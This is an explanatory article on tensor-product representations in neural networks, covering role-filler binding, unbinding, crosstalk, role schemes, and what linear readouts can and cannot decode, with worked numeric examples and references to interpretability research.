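# Tensor-product representations of context in neural networks, and whether they make learned symbolic structure inspectable

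## How a network can represent the order of words

A tensor-product representation encodes an ordered set of symbols, such as the words of a sentence, as a single array of numbers. The array is built by multiplying together shorter lists of numbers that stand for the symbols or their places. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced the method in the late 1980s as a design for neural networks that process language. Since 2019, researchers have also explored the hypothesis that ordinary training leads networks to form such representations even when nobody designed them to. If so, one could look inside a language model and use a known formula to find who did what to whom. How far the formula would help anyone read, change or trust a network depends on what one means by inspecting a network.

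### Tokens and hidden vectors

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model then looks up each token's embedding vector in a table. This vector is a list of numbers adjusted during training, and all the model's later computation is arithmetic on vectors.

A recurrent network processes tokens one at a time. At each step it combines the new token's embedding with its hidden vector, the list of numbers left over from the step before, to produce a new hidden vector. After the last token, one fixed-length vector has to hold everything the rest of the network will need. For example, in a network that learns to reverse lists of letters, one half, the encoder, turns Q M Z into a vector, and the other half, the decoder, has to produce Z M Q from that vector alone. The vector must therefore carry both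 the letters and their positions.

A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, keeps a separate hidden vector for every token. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of papers on the inner workings of these models, describes each vector's path through the layers as a residual stream. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its result back to the stream. At the end, an "unembedding" turns the vector into scores for the next token. In most language models, information flows only from left to right, so the full stop is the first token whose vector can reflect the whole sentence. This is partly why McCoy, Soulos and colleagues chose to analyse full stops in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). The vectors in the seven models they examined had between 1,600 and 5,376 entries.

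Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer, does not by itself register order. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves for the basic case that shuffling the input vectors shuffles the output vectors in the same way but leaves them otherwise unchanged. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) describes how GPT-2 represents order by adding a learned position vector to each embedding, xᵢ = eᵢ + pᵢ. According to *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025), a stack of several left-to-right layers is sensitive to every position without such vectors, though a single layer is not.

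The simplest way to find out what information a hidden vector contains is to use a linear readout, or linear probe. This is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b. A researcher fits the weights on labelled examples so that the sum predicts some property, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural.

### Why adding word vectors is not enough

Suppose the vectors for three words are dogs = (1, 2), chase = (2, 0) and cats = (3, 1). The easiest way to get one vector for "dogs chase cats" is to add them, which gives (6, 3). But "cats chase dogs" also gives (6, 3), because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Adding vectors would also fail to distinguish 4 − 7 from 7 − 4, or a line of code that joins x to y from one that joins y to x. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network, or a brain, can tie a thing to the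 place it occupies.

Adding a position vector to each word vector, as GPT-2 does, is not enough to preserve word order when the results are summed into one vector. "Dogs chase cats" gives (dogs + p₁) + (chase + p₂) + (cats + p₃), and "cats chase dogs" gives the same total, because both sentences use the same word vectors and the same position vectors. A transformer can avoid this problem while it keeps its tokens in separate vectors, but the problem returns wherever one vector has to hold more than one thing.

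*Slot Machines* (2026) reports that language models hold information about several entities at a single token position, and that most of the models tested, including some large ones, had trouble with a simple question that requires keeping the entities apart. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten tasks, finds that position reliably indicates which entities go together only near the beginning and end of the context. In the middle, the positional signal becomes diffuse, and the models also rely on other signals. So language models do bind entities together, but unevenly, and they are unlikely to use one simple code everywhere.

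### The linear representation hypothesis

Much current work on reading hidden vectors rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden vectors. Elhage and colleagues popularized this wording in 2022. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The weak version is hard to falsify, but there is evidence against the strong one, since language models represent the days of the week in a circle.

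If the hypothesis is read as a claim about sums, it has trouble representing word order. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write that reading as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present. If the concepts are the numbers 2, 1 and 7, then the lists 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same code. Treating each pairing of a number with a position as a separate concept would distinguish them. Lists of six positions with a vocabulary of 20 numbers would then need 120 vectors, which is manageable. Pairing every English word with every grammatical position would take vastly more, and nothing in the scheme would connect "cats as subject" with "cats as object".

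In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, however, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, including claims about constant offsets between vectors, what a readout can decode, and sums of feature directions. Only the sum of word concepts loses word order. A linear readout can still decode which word is the subject from some vectors, including tensor-product representations.

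### Outer products, order, rank and singular values

The tensor product of two vectors, also called the outer product, is the table of all products of an entry of one with an entry of the other. With the vectors above, dogs ⊗ cats is

| | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 1 |
| **2** | 6 | 2 |

The reverse product, cats ⊗ dogs, has the rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). Unlike the sum, the product depends on the order of the words.

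The order of a tensor is the number of indices needed to locate an entry. A vector has order one and a table has order two. The product dogs ⊗ chase ⊗ cats has order three. It is a 2 × 2 × 2 block of eight numbers, each the product of three entries, one from each vector. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) calls the order the "rank", which now more often means something else.

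Rank, in that other meaning, is the smallest number of simple products that add up to a given table or tensor. The table for dogs ⊗ cats has rank one, since its second row is twice its first. Adding the table for cats ⊗ dogs gives the rows (6, 7) and (7, 4). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so no single product of two vectors gives this table, and its rank is two.

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple products, σ₁ u₁ ⊗ v₁ + σ₂ u₂ ⊗ v₂ + …. The u's are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. The positive numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values, and there are as many of them as the rank of the matrix. Truncation keeps the largest components and discards the rest. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1, and keeping only the larger component gives a rank-one approximation with rows (3, 0)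 and (0, 0).

### Two constructions

There are two ways to build an ordered context out of tensor products, and writers often confuse them.

The role–filler sum, Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ, multiplies the vector for each element (the filler) by the vector for its place (the role) and adds the results. For the example sentence "dogs chase cats", the sum is dogs ⊗ subject + chase ⊗ verb + cats ⊗ object. The resulting table of numbers stays the same size however many pairs are added.

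The token product is the tensor product of all the token vectors, x₁ ⊗ x₂ ⊗ … ⊗ xₙ, and uses no roles, so the example becomes dogs ⊗ chase ⊗ cats. The order of the factors represents word order, and each additional token adds one index to the tensor.

### The dispute about symbols

The role–filler sum came out of an argument about whether neural networks could be a theory of the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought needs symbols with parts. Their main evidence was what they called systematicity, which means, for example, that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". We would expect this if both thoughts consist of the same parts. We would have no reason to expect it if each thought is a single labelled unit in a network, because the unit has no parts, even if its label does.

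Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered encoding a word and its grammatical role together as a single feature. A network might then represent "John loves Mary" with the features John-subject, loves and Mary-object. But "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would have the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Finer features, such as "agent of loving Mary", would distinguish the two, but Fodor and Pylyshyn estimated that the network would then need about as many primitive features as a language has sentences. They granted that a network could implement a symbol system, but thought the network would then explain the hardware, while the symbols explained the thinking.

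Smolensky wrote in 1990 that his work began as a response to this attack, but his first short account, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, was presented in 1987, before the attack appeared in print. Earlier networks had represented sequences with a separate pool of units for each position. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had seven pools for a window of seven letters. This design fixes the maximum length of a sequence, and it gives the same letter in two neighbouring positions two codes with nothing in common. Smolensky replaced each pool with a role vector. All the bound pairs are then added together across the same units, and an operation called unbinding can still recover each filler, provided that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

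The 1987 account also contains an early token product. To encode the vowel of "week", Smolensky bound it to the role "between w and k", which he built from the vectors for w and k. The result is i ⊗ (w ⊗ k), the product of the vectors for three speech sounds. This is probably one source of the confusion between the constructions, because a role–filler sum is a sum of short token products when the roles are neighbouring tokens.

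The role–filler sum is a good but incomplete answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The vector for "dogs" is the same whether dogs chase or flee, so the codes of related sentences do share parts. But if the only roles are "agent" and "patient", the puzzle about Mary and Sally returns, because a sum of pairs has no more order than a set of features. Solving it requires roles that also specify the clause. Fodor and Pylyshyn also asked for more than shared parts. They wrote that in a true symbol system the structure of the symbols causes the behaviour, and no definition of a vector can establish that for a particular network.

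Smolensky thought that "the information processed often has useful symbolic descriptions", but that the processing itself is parallel and approximate. He did not want to rebuild a serial symbol machine out of network units. Some colleagues expected networks to learn their own representations without help from theorists. Smolensky replied that someone would still have to explain how the learned representations work, and that merely observing networks had not been enough. Today's language models do learn their own representations, and researchers still have to explain how those work.

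### Four meanings of "inspectable"

A researcher who calls the structure in a trained network inspectable may mean that it passes any one of four tests, and a network can pass one while failing another.

In the weakest sense, a network represents structure if a linear readout can recover which filler stands in which role. Lee and colleagues call a property linearly represented if some weights W and b keep the average error of Wh + b below a chosen tolerance, where h is the hidden vector, for a stated model, layer, property and set of data. Whether a readout succeeds can depend on the choice of property. Nanda and colleagues fitted readouts to the hidden vectors of a model trained on records of games of Othello, a board game with white and black stones. Readouts for "white or black" were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while readouts for "mine or yours" reached 99 per cent. Even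 a perfect readout shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

Rebuilding the vector is a more demanding test. Researchers fit an explicit formula, such as W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, replace the network's own vector with the result, and measure how often the output is still right. This share is the reconstruction accuracy. The formula is unlikely to fit by chance because it constrains how the vectors for different sequences relate. If roles count from the left, for instance, the vector for Q M Z minus the vector for Q S plus the vector for V S must equal the vector for V M Z. But McCoy and colleagues point out that a formula with richer roles than the network has can fit just as well, so a good fit does not establish which roles the network uses.

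Another test is to edit one part of the vector and check whether the behaviour changes as the formula predicts. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", we can move "clever" from the role of subject adjective to that of object adjective, and the network should continue as if the lawyer were the clever one. Unlike decoding, editing tests whether that part of the vector causes the behaviour. A good readout does not automatically provide a good edit. Yao and colleagues show that the two transform differently. If we multiply a coordinate of the hidden vectors by ten, an edit along that coordinate must grow tenfold, while the readout's weight on it must shrink tenfold.

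The last test is whether the formula extends to new pairings of words and roles. Researchers fit it on sentences that contain "scientist" but never as the subject, then test it on sentences where "scientist" is the subject. A list with a separate vector for each word in each role could pass the decoding, rebuilding and editing tests for every pair it contains, but it would have no vector for "scientist" as subject. Of the four tests, this one comes closest to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by systematicity.

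## Binding tokens to positions

The role–filler sum can encode "scientist" as a subject even if the word has never been a subject before, because it combines one vector for the word with another for the role. Smolensky splits the construction into three choices: how to divide a structure into roles and fillers, how to represent one pair, and how to represent several pairs at once. The string *aba*, for instance, becomes three statements: *a* is first, *b* is second, *a* is third. A tensor product represents each statement, and adding the products represents "and". Addition ignores the order of the statements, but that order doesn't matter because each statement includes a position.

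### Building the sum

We can keep the word vectors dogs = (1, 2), chase = (2, 0) and cats = (3, 1), and choose a vector for each role:

subject = (1, 0, 0), verb = (1, 1, 0), object = (0, 1, 1).

The numbers are arbitrary, except that the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the other two. Each role vector has three entries because three vectors with two entries each can never be independent.

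The tensor product of each word with its role is a table with two rows and three columns, and we add the three tables entry by entry.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| dogs ⊗ subject | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| chase ⊗ verb | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| cats ⊗ object | 0, 3, 3 | 0, 1, 1 |
| **Sum** | **3, 5, 3** | **2, 1, 1** |

The same procedure for "cats chase dogs" gives the rows (5, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 2), so the two sentences now have different codes.

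If the role vectors were (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the columns of the sum would be the three word vectors side by side. NETtalk's separate pools of units work this way. With the earlier role vectors, the second column is chase + cats, and no column contains only the verb's vector.

### Getting the words back

Unbinding uses a second set of vectors, one for each role. We want each unbinding vector uⱼ to have a dot product of 1 with role vector rⱼ and 0 with every other role vector. The u's that satisfy this condition, rᵢ · uⱼ = δᵢⱼ, are the dual vectors of the r's.

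To unbind role j, we take the dot product of each row of the table with uⱼ. The rows of a single product f ⊗ r are all multiples of r, with the entries of f as the multipliers, so the result is f times the number r · uⱼ. For the whole sum T = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ, this gives

T uⱼ = Σ fᵢ (rᵢ · uⱼ) = Σ fᵢ δᵢⱼ = fⱼ.

Every term but one vanishes, and the filler of role j comes back exactly.

If the role vectors are independent, their dual vectors exist and can be computed from the matrix R whose columns are the role vectors. When R is square, it has an inverse, and *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) points out that the rows of R⁻¹ are the unbinding vectors. This follows because R⁻¹R has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When the role vectors have more entries than there are roles, R is not square, but the rows of (RᵀR)⁻¹Rᵀ can serve as the unbinding vectors.

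In the example, the unbinding vectors are (1, −1, 1) for the subject, (0, 1, −1) for the verb and (0, 0, 1) for the object. To find the subject of the sentence with rows (3, 5, 3) and (2, 1, 1), we compute 3 − 5 + 3 = 1 and 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. The result, (1, 2), is the vector for dogs. The verb is (5 − 3, 1 − 1) = (2, 0), the vector for chase, and the object is (3, 1), the vector for cats.

The word vectors did not have to be independent for this, and with two entries each they could not be. They need to be independent only if we want to find which role a given word has. Smolensky notes that the algebra allows this, since a tensor product treats its two factors alike. But if a word has several roles, unbinding by that word gives the sum of all its role vectors. Similarly, if two words share one role, unbinding that role gives the sum of the two word vectors.

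Some changes to a structure can also be made with simple operations on its code. Smolensky shows that a single linear operation can remove the first element of a string and move the others up one place. It replaces each role vector with the one before it and leaves the fillers alone, so it works for any string. In our example, the matrix with rows (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1) exchanges the subject and object vectors and leaves the verb vector unchanged. Applied to the rows (3, 5, 3) and (2, 1, 1), it gives (5, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 2), which is the code for "cats chase dogs". The same matrix would exchange the subject and object of any sentence of this form, including sentences with words that were given vectors after the matrix was made.

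### Crosstalk

Suppose that there is room for only two entries in each role vector:

subject = (1, 0), verb = (0.6, 0.8), object = (0, 1).

The verb vector is now 0.6 times the subject vector plus 0.8 times the object vector. Any vector orthogonal to both the subject and object vectors is therefore also orthogonal to the verb vector, so the verb has no unbinding vector. We can still unbind with the role vectors themselves, which Smolensky calls the self-addressing procedure.

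The code for "dogs chase cats" is now the table with rows (2.2, 4.6) and (2, 1). Unbinding with the subject vector gives (2.2, 2), which is dogs + 0.6 chase. Dogs is still the nearest of the three words, though cats is almost as near. Unbinding with the verb vector gives 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 4.6 = 5 in the first entry and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 in the second. The result, (5, 2), is chase + 0.6 dogs + 0.8 cats. The nearest word to it is cats, so decoding by nearest word gives the wrong verb.

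This contamination is crosstalk. In general, when we unbind role i with its own vector, the filler of role j intrudes with a weight of

(rᵢ · rⱼ) / (rᵢ · rᵢ)

relative to the correct filler. For role vectors of equal length, this is the cosine of the angle between them. It is zero if the vectors are perpendicular, and close to one if the roles have nearly the same code.

Information can survive crosstalk. The three words can form 27 strings of three, counting repetitions, and each string has a different table even with the two-entry roles. A decoder that knew the vocabulary could find the right string by comparing the table with all 27. But there is no longer a simple linear operation that would recover every possible word. McCoy and colleagues also note that unbinding can still be accurate in practice when the role vectors are not independent.

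When role vectors have more entries, a moderate number of roles interfere only slightly. Smolensky calculates that for role vectors of length one, pointing in random directions in N dimensions, the average size of an intrusion is about √(2/(π(N − 1))). For N = 100 this is 0.08, so the intrusions would add up to the size of the correct filler at about 13 pairs. He considers this estimate very conservative because it adds the sizes of the errors, while real errors have both signs and partly cancel. He also considers the gradual decline an advantage over separate pools, since a role–filler sum can always hold one more pair, with slightly more noise in all the others.

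### Choosing the roles

The algebra is the same for any roles, but the choice of roles determines which structures get similar codes and which get identical ones. The table shows seven role schemes for "big dogs chase cats", where # marks the edge of the sentence.

| Role scheme | big | dogs | chase | cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Right-to-left | 4th from end | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | last |
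| Bidirectional | (1, 4) | (2, 3) | (3, 2) | (4, 1) |
| Predecessor | after # | after big | after dogs | after chase |
| Neighbour | # _ dogs | big _ chase | dogs _ cats | chase _ # |
| Syntactic | subject adjective | subject noun | verb | object noun |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

If we delete "big", every remaining word's left-to-right role changes, but its right-to-left role stays the same. The syntactic roles stay the same too, and would also do so if we added an adverb at the end. Bidirectional roles, which combine the counts from the left and the right, all change. They are still the most flexible of the three counting schemes, because the bidirectional scheme becomes the left-to-right one if we give (2, 1), (2, 2), (2, 3) and so on the same vector.

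The bag of words gives every token the same role r, so the sum becomes (Σ fᵢ) ⊗ r. This is the sum of the word vectors multiplied by a constant vector, so it contains no information about word order.

Neighbour roles suit tasks in which a token's surroundings matter more than its absolute position. Smolensky's example is the English past tense, where the ending depends on the verb's last sound, as in "weeded", "buzzed" and "bussed", however many sounds come before it. Neighbour roles also help when one vector holds several strings. Under left-to-right roles, the codes of *ab* and *cd* add up to the same total as those of *ad* and *cb*. If the first letter's role is instead "just before *b*" or "just before *d*", the two totals differ.

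On the other hand, neighbour roles can fail to distinguish one string from another. Smolensky observes that *aaa* and *aaaa* contain the same set of pairs. Adding a pair each time it occurs would separate these two, but not *aaabaa* and *aabaaa*, which contain the same six pairs, once each, in a different order. Predecessor roles have a similar weakness, so McCoy and colleagues tested them only on lists without repeated words. The number of neighbour roles also grows quickly. Strings of up to six English letters have 21 bidirectional roles but 729 neighbour roles.

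A role–filler formula is not a definite claim about a network until someone specifies the roles. Experiments are needed to find out which role schemes fit real networks.

### Roles inside roles

A role can itself have parts, which solves Fodor and Pylyshyn's puzzle about "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally". We first encode each clause as an ordinary role–filler sum, and then use each of the two sums as a filler:

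A tensor-product representation can encode the clauses "John loves Mary" and "Bill hates Sally" together by binding each word to its role, summing the bindings within each clause, binding each sum to a vector for its clause, and adding the results: (John ⊗ agent + loves ⊗ verb + Mary ⊗ patient) ⊗ clause₁ + (Bill ⊗ agent + hates ⊗ verb + Sally ⊗ patient) ⊗ clause₂.

This expands to a sum of six products, each with three factors. One of them is Mary ⊗ patient ⊗ clause₁. If Mary and Sally change places, that term becomes Sally ⊗ patient ⊗ clause₁, so the code changes.

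Unbinding now works in stages. The unbinding vector for clause₁ removes the second clause and leaves the same code that "John loves Mary" would have by itself. Unbinding the patient role from that code gives Mary.

We can treat a syntax tree in the same way if every branching point has a left and a right branch. For the tree [dogs [chase cats]], the code is

dogs ⊗ left + chase ⊗ left ⊗ right + cats ⊗ right ⊗ right.

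"Chase" is the left branch of the right branch, and its two role factors record that path. The first term is a table with two indices, but the others have three, so we cannot add them entry by entry. A network would need a separate block of units for each depth of the tree.

In his main treatment of trees, Smolensky avoids this by giving every path its own independent role vector, so that all words remain in one table. He proves that extracting a tree's left or right branch and joining two trees into a larger one are then linear operations. Unbinding once by a word also finds its position in the tree, without a search through the branches. However, trees of unlimited depth need infinitely many independent role vectors.

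*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) used such paths as one of its role schemes for strings of digits. In the string 3116, grouped as [3 [[1 1] 6]], the first 1 has the role "right, left, left" and the second has "right, left, right". The two 1s therefore have the same filler vector but different codes.

The parts of a role can also be tokens, as in Smolensky's code for the vowel of "week". The entries of such a product can act as conjunctive features, which are active only when several tokens appear together.

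### Mixing the entries

A network trained in the ordinary way has no reason to lay out its vector as a table of filler entries against role entries. Its hidden vector might have 127 entries, for example. Since 127 is a prime number, the only tables of that size have a single row or a single column. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues therefore added a step to Smolensky's proposal, and found that their approximations needed it. They write the table as one long list, multiply it by a matrix W, and in later work also add a constant vector b:

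h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

McCoy and colleagues illustrate the effect with pairs of letters. Let A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and let the roles "first" and "second" be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The code for CA is then simply (3, 1), which anyone with the key can read. Now take W with rows (2, 1) and (1, −1), and b = (5, 0). CA becomes

(2 × 3 + 1 + 5, 3 − 1) = (12, 2).

Neither entry stands for a letter any more. A first entry of 12 could also come from BC, since 2 × 2 + 3 + 5 = 12, and a second entry of 2 means only that the first letter is two places after the second. A linear readout can still recover the first letter of any pair by adding the two entries, subtracting 5 and dividing by 3. Here that gives (12 + 2 − 5)/3 = 3, or C.

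The structure survives because the same W and b are applied to every code. They can rotate, stretch and shift the space, but changing the first letter from A to C still moves the vector by a fixed amount, whatever the second letter is. If W has an inverse, W⁻¹(h − b) restores the original table, and unbinding proceeds as before. These steps are all linear, so they can be combined into one.

When the table is larger than the hidden vector, W has no inverse. In one of the networks that Zhang and McCoy studied, the table had 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries and the hidden vector only 256. They found that an approximate inverse often works, and suggest that the codes may fill only a small part of the space of possible tables. The number of possible pairs supports this, since 20 numbers and six positions give only 120. The codes therefore occupy at most 120 dimensions, which can fit in a vector with 256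 entries.

The approximate inverse is delicate, however. If W shrinks some direction almost to nothing, undoing it magnifies any small error in that direction. Zhang and McCoy use a version that damps such directions:

W⁺ = (WᵀW + λI)⁻¹Wᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that sets the strength of the damping. They report that the choice of λ is crucial. In one early experiment, the inverse recovered the table from the formula's own vectors but not from the network's hidden vectors, even though the two were closely correlated. A good fit between the formula and a network therefore does not guarantee that people can run the formula backwards on that network.

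Smolensky cautions against treating all linear transformations of a code as equivalent. Linear networks that use separate pools behave the same way as linear networks that mix everything together, but damage to a few units affects them differently, and the usual learning procedures can learn different things. With nonlinear units, the two kinds of network are no longer equivalent in behavior.

### What a linear readout can find

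A linear readout can detect whether the subject is "dogs". In the first example, unbinding the subject gives one of three word vectors. The second entry minus the first is 1 for dogs, −2 for chase and −2 for cats. If we add 2 and divide by 3, we get 1 when the subject is dogs and 0 otherwise. Unbinding and subtracting are both weighted sums, so they combine into one weighted sum over the six entries of the table. Zhang and McCoy derive the weights for the general case, including the step that undoes W, so we can write down a readout for "which token is in position j" without training it.

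A linear readout can combine information from several positions. Whatever its weights, its score for a role–filler sum is a constant plus one number for each bound pair, and the number for "A in position 1" does not depend on what is in position 2. So it can count how often A occurs. With a threshold, it can also detect a particular string. For example, it can detect AB by giving one point for A in position 1 and one point for B in position 2, and accepting any score above 1.5.

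But no linear readout can tell whether positions 1 and 2 hold the same token. For the proof we need only two tokens, A and B, with any vectors at all, and any vectors r₁ and r₂ for the two positions. The codes of the four possible strings are:

- AA: A ⊗ r₁ + A ⊗ r₂
- BB: B ⊗ r₁ + B ⊗ r₂
- AB: A ⊗ r₁ + B ⊗ r₂
- BA: B ⊗ r₁ + A ⊗ r₂

Add the codes of AA and BB. The total contains each of the four products A ⊗ r₁, A ⊗ r₂, B ⊗ r₁ and B ⊗ r₂ exactly once. The total for AB and BA contains the same four products. Hence

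code(AA) + code(BB) = code(AB) + code(BA).

Multiplying by W preserves this equation, and the constant b adds 2b to both sides, so it also holds for the transformed vectors h.

Now take any readout s(h) = w · h + c. Adding its scores for two strings gives w · (the sum of their vectors) + 2c. Since the sums of the vectors are equal,

s(AA) + s(BB) = s(AB) + s(BA).

Suppose the readout could separate equal tokens from unequal ones. Then for some threshold t, the scores of AA and BB would both be above t, and those of AB and BA would both be at or below it. The left side would be greater than 2t and the right side would be at most 2t, which contradicts the equation. If the readout instead gave low scores to equal tokens, the same argument would apply with the sides exchanged. So no such readout exists, however many entries the vectors have. ∎

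In the letter example before mixing, the codes of AA, AB, BA and BB are (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), the corners of a square. AA and BB lie on one diagonal and AB and BA on the other, so no straight line can separate the strings with equal tokens from the rest. A line can still put three of the four corners on the correct side, which means a readout could score 75 per cent on these strings, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, without detecting whether the tokens are equal.

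The idea behind the proof is in Smolensky's analysis of memory. He took the strings *ax*, *bx*, *ay* and *by* and gave them the coefficients +1, −1, −1 and +1. The weighted sum of their codes is zero, so a linear memory cannot learn arbitrary responses to all four strings, although it can for any three. Setting *x* to *a* and *y* to *b* gives the case of equal tokens. He concluded that networks would often need "hidden" units between input and output to capture such combinations.

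The limit lies in the readout, since the code still contains both tokens. We can unbind the two positions separately and compare the results, for example with a dot product. With A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), the dot product is 1 for equal tokens and 0 for unequal ones. This multiplies entries of the code together, which a weighted sum cannot do but a network with nonlinear units can at least approximate. So if a linear readout fails to find a relation between two positions, that is not evidence that the network lacks the tokens or their order.

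The proof also depends on the roles. It covers all three counting schemes, and it covers syntactic roles if the question is whether the subject and object are the same noun. It does not apply to predecessor roles, where the second token of AA contributes A ⊗ "after A" and the second token of AB contributes B ⊗ "after A". The two totals now differ, provided that A and B have different vectors and so do "after A" and "after B". A linear readout can then detect a repeated token, because the role already encodes the previous token.

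## Multiplying tokens together to get readable n-gram features

The limit on linear readouts also affects negation. Suppose we want "very good" and "not bad" to score high, and "not good" and "very bad" to score low. With left-to-right roles, no linear readout of a role–filler sum can do this, for the same reason that none can detect equal tokens. The score depends on the pair of words, and the sum has no entry for a pair. The token product, x₁ ⊗ x₂ ⊗ … ⊗ xₙ, has an entry for every combination, so with suitable token vectors, a linear readout can give each n-gram (a sequence of n consecutive tokens) its own weight.

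### One entry for each n-gram

A one-hot vector has a 1 in one entry and 0 in all the others. In a vocabulary of three words, we can choose dogs = (1, 0, 0), chase = (0, 1, 0) and cats = (0, 0, 1). The token product dogs ⊗ chase is a 3 × 3 table with a 1 in the first row and second column, and zeros elsewhere.

The general proof is short. The entry of x₁ ⊗ … ⊗ xₙ at place (i₁, …, iₙ) is

x₁[i₁] × x₂[i₂] × … × xₙ[iₙ],

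where xₖ[i] is entry i of the vector xₖ. If the vectors are one-hot, the factor xₖ[iₖ] is 1 when the kth token is word number iₖ, and 0 otherwise. The product is therefore 1 when the tokens are exactly the words i₁, …, iₙ in that order, and 0 for every other n-gram. So each n-gram turns on one entry, and no two n-grams turn on the same entry. Only one term of a linear readout is then not zero, so the score of an n-gram is the weight on its own entry, plus the readout's constant if it has one. Conversely, we can give the n-grams any scores we like by using those scores as the weights. ∎

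For example, a small collection of text might contain ten pairs of neighbouring words: "dogs chase" four times, "chase cats" three times, "cats chase" twice and "chase dogs" once. We can use each pair's share of the total as its weight.

| First word | then dogs | then chase | then cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dogs** | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **chase** | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **cats** | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The product chase ⊗ cats has its 1 in the second row and third column, so the readout gives 0.3. We can read the other eight weights the same way. If we had the readout but not the table, we could recover the table by scoring all nine pairs.

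In *A Generalized Language Model in Tensor Space*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) build a language model on this construction. They prove that with one-hot vectors, the entries of the weight tensor are the probabilities of the word sequences. To leave a position open, they replace its token vector with a vector of ones. In our example, chase ⊗ (1, 1, 1) has ones across the second row, so the weights in that row add up to 0.1 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.4, the probability that a pair begins with "chase". The probability of "cats" after "chase" is then 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. A traditional n-gram language model makes the same estimate by dividing counts, here three by four.

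The table can also express relations that the readout of a role–filler sum could not. For instance, weights of 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere detect a repeated token. But different one-hot n-grams have no nonzero entries in common, so if "cats chase" never occurs in the training data, the data do not determine its weight, however often "dogs chase" occurs. The token product therefore makes every weight readable but does badly on new pairings of words, where the role–filler sum does well. Each additional token also multiplies the number of weights by the vocabulary size.

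### Adding a constant

The plain token product has entries only for complete n-grams. If we put a 1 in front of each token vector, the product also has entries for every shorter combination of tokens. For "dogs chase", the product (1, x₁) ⊗ (1, x₂) is the following table.

| | 1 | dogs second | chase second | cats second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **dogs first** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
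| **chase first** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **cats first** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four entries are on: the constant, "dogs first", "chase second" and the pair. In general, each entry is a product with one factor per position, either a word or 1, and a 1 means the entry doesn't depend on the word in that position. An n-gram therefore turns on 2ⁿ entries. "Dogs chase cats" turns on eight, including "dogs _ cats", which is on whatever the middle word is.

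With these entries, we can handle negation by using the weights on pairs to correct the weights on single words. Let "good" in second place have a weight of 1, "bad" in second place −1, the pair "not good" −2, the pair "not bad" 2, and everything else 0. "Very good" then scores 1, "very bad" −1, "not good" 1 − 2 = −1 and "not bad" −1 + 2 = 1. The weight on a pair is now the pair's score minus the weights of its individual words.

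However, the weights are no longer unique. We could add 5 to the weight for "not" in first place and subtract 5 from the weight of every pair that begins with "not", and all scores would stay the same. Shifts like this can give "not good" any weight, so to interpret the weights we need a convention that rules them out, such as requiring the pair weights in each row and column to add up to zero.

### Neighbour roles and Wickelfeatures

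With neighbour roles, a role–filler sum adds one product, xᵢ ⊗ (xᵢ₋₁ ⊗ xᵢ₊₁), for each token i. If the token vectors are one-hot, each entry of the sum counts how often one trigram, a sequence of three tokens, occurs in the text.

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, used features of this kind in a network that learned to turn the sounds of "come" into those of "came". They started from Wickelgren's proposal to represent a word by triples, each made up of a sound and its two neighbours, which they called Wickelphones. With 35 sounds there are 35³ = 42,875 Wickelphones, and a network with one input and one output unit for each would have needed about two billion connections. Wickelphones are also very specific, so "slit" and "silt" have none in common.

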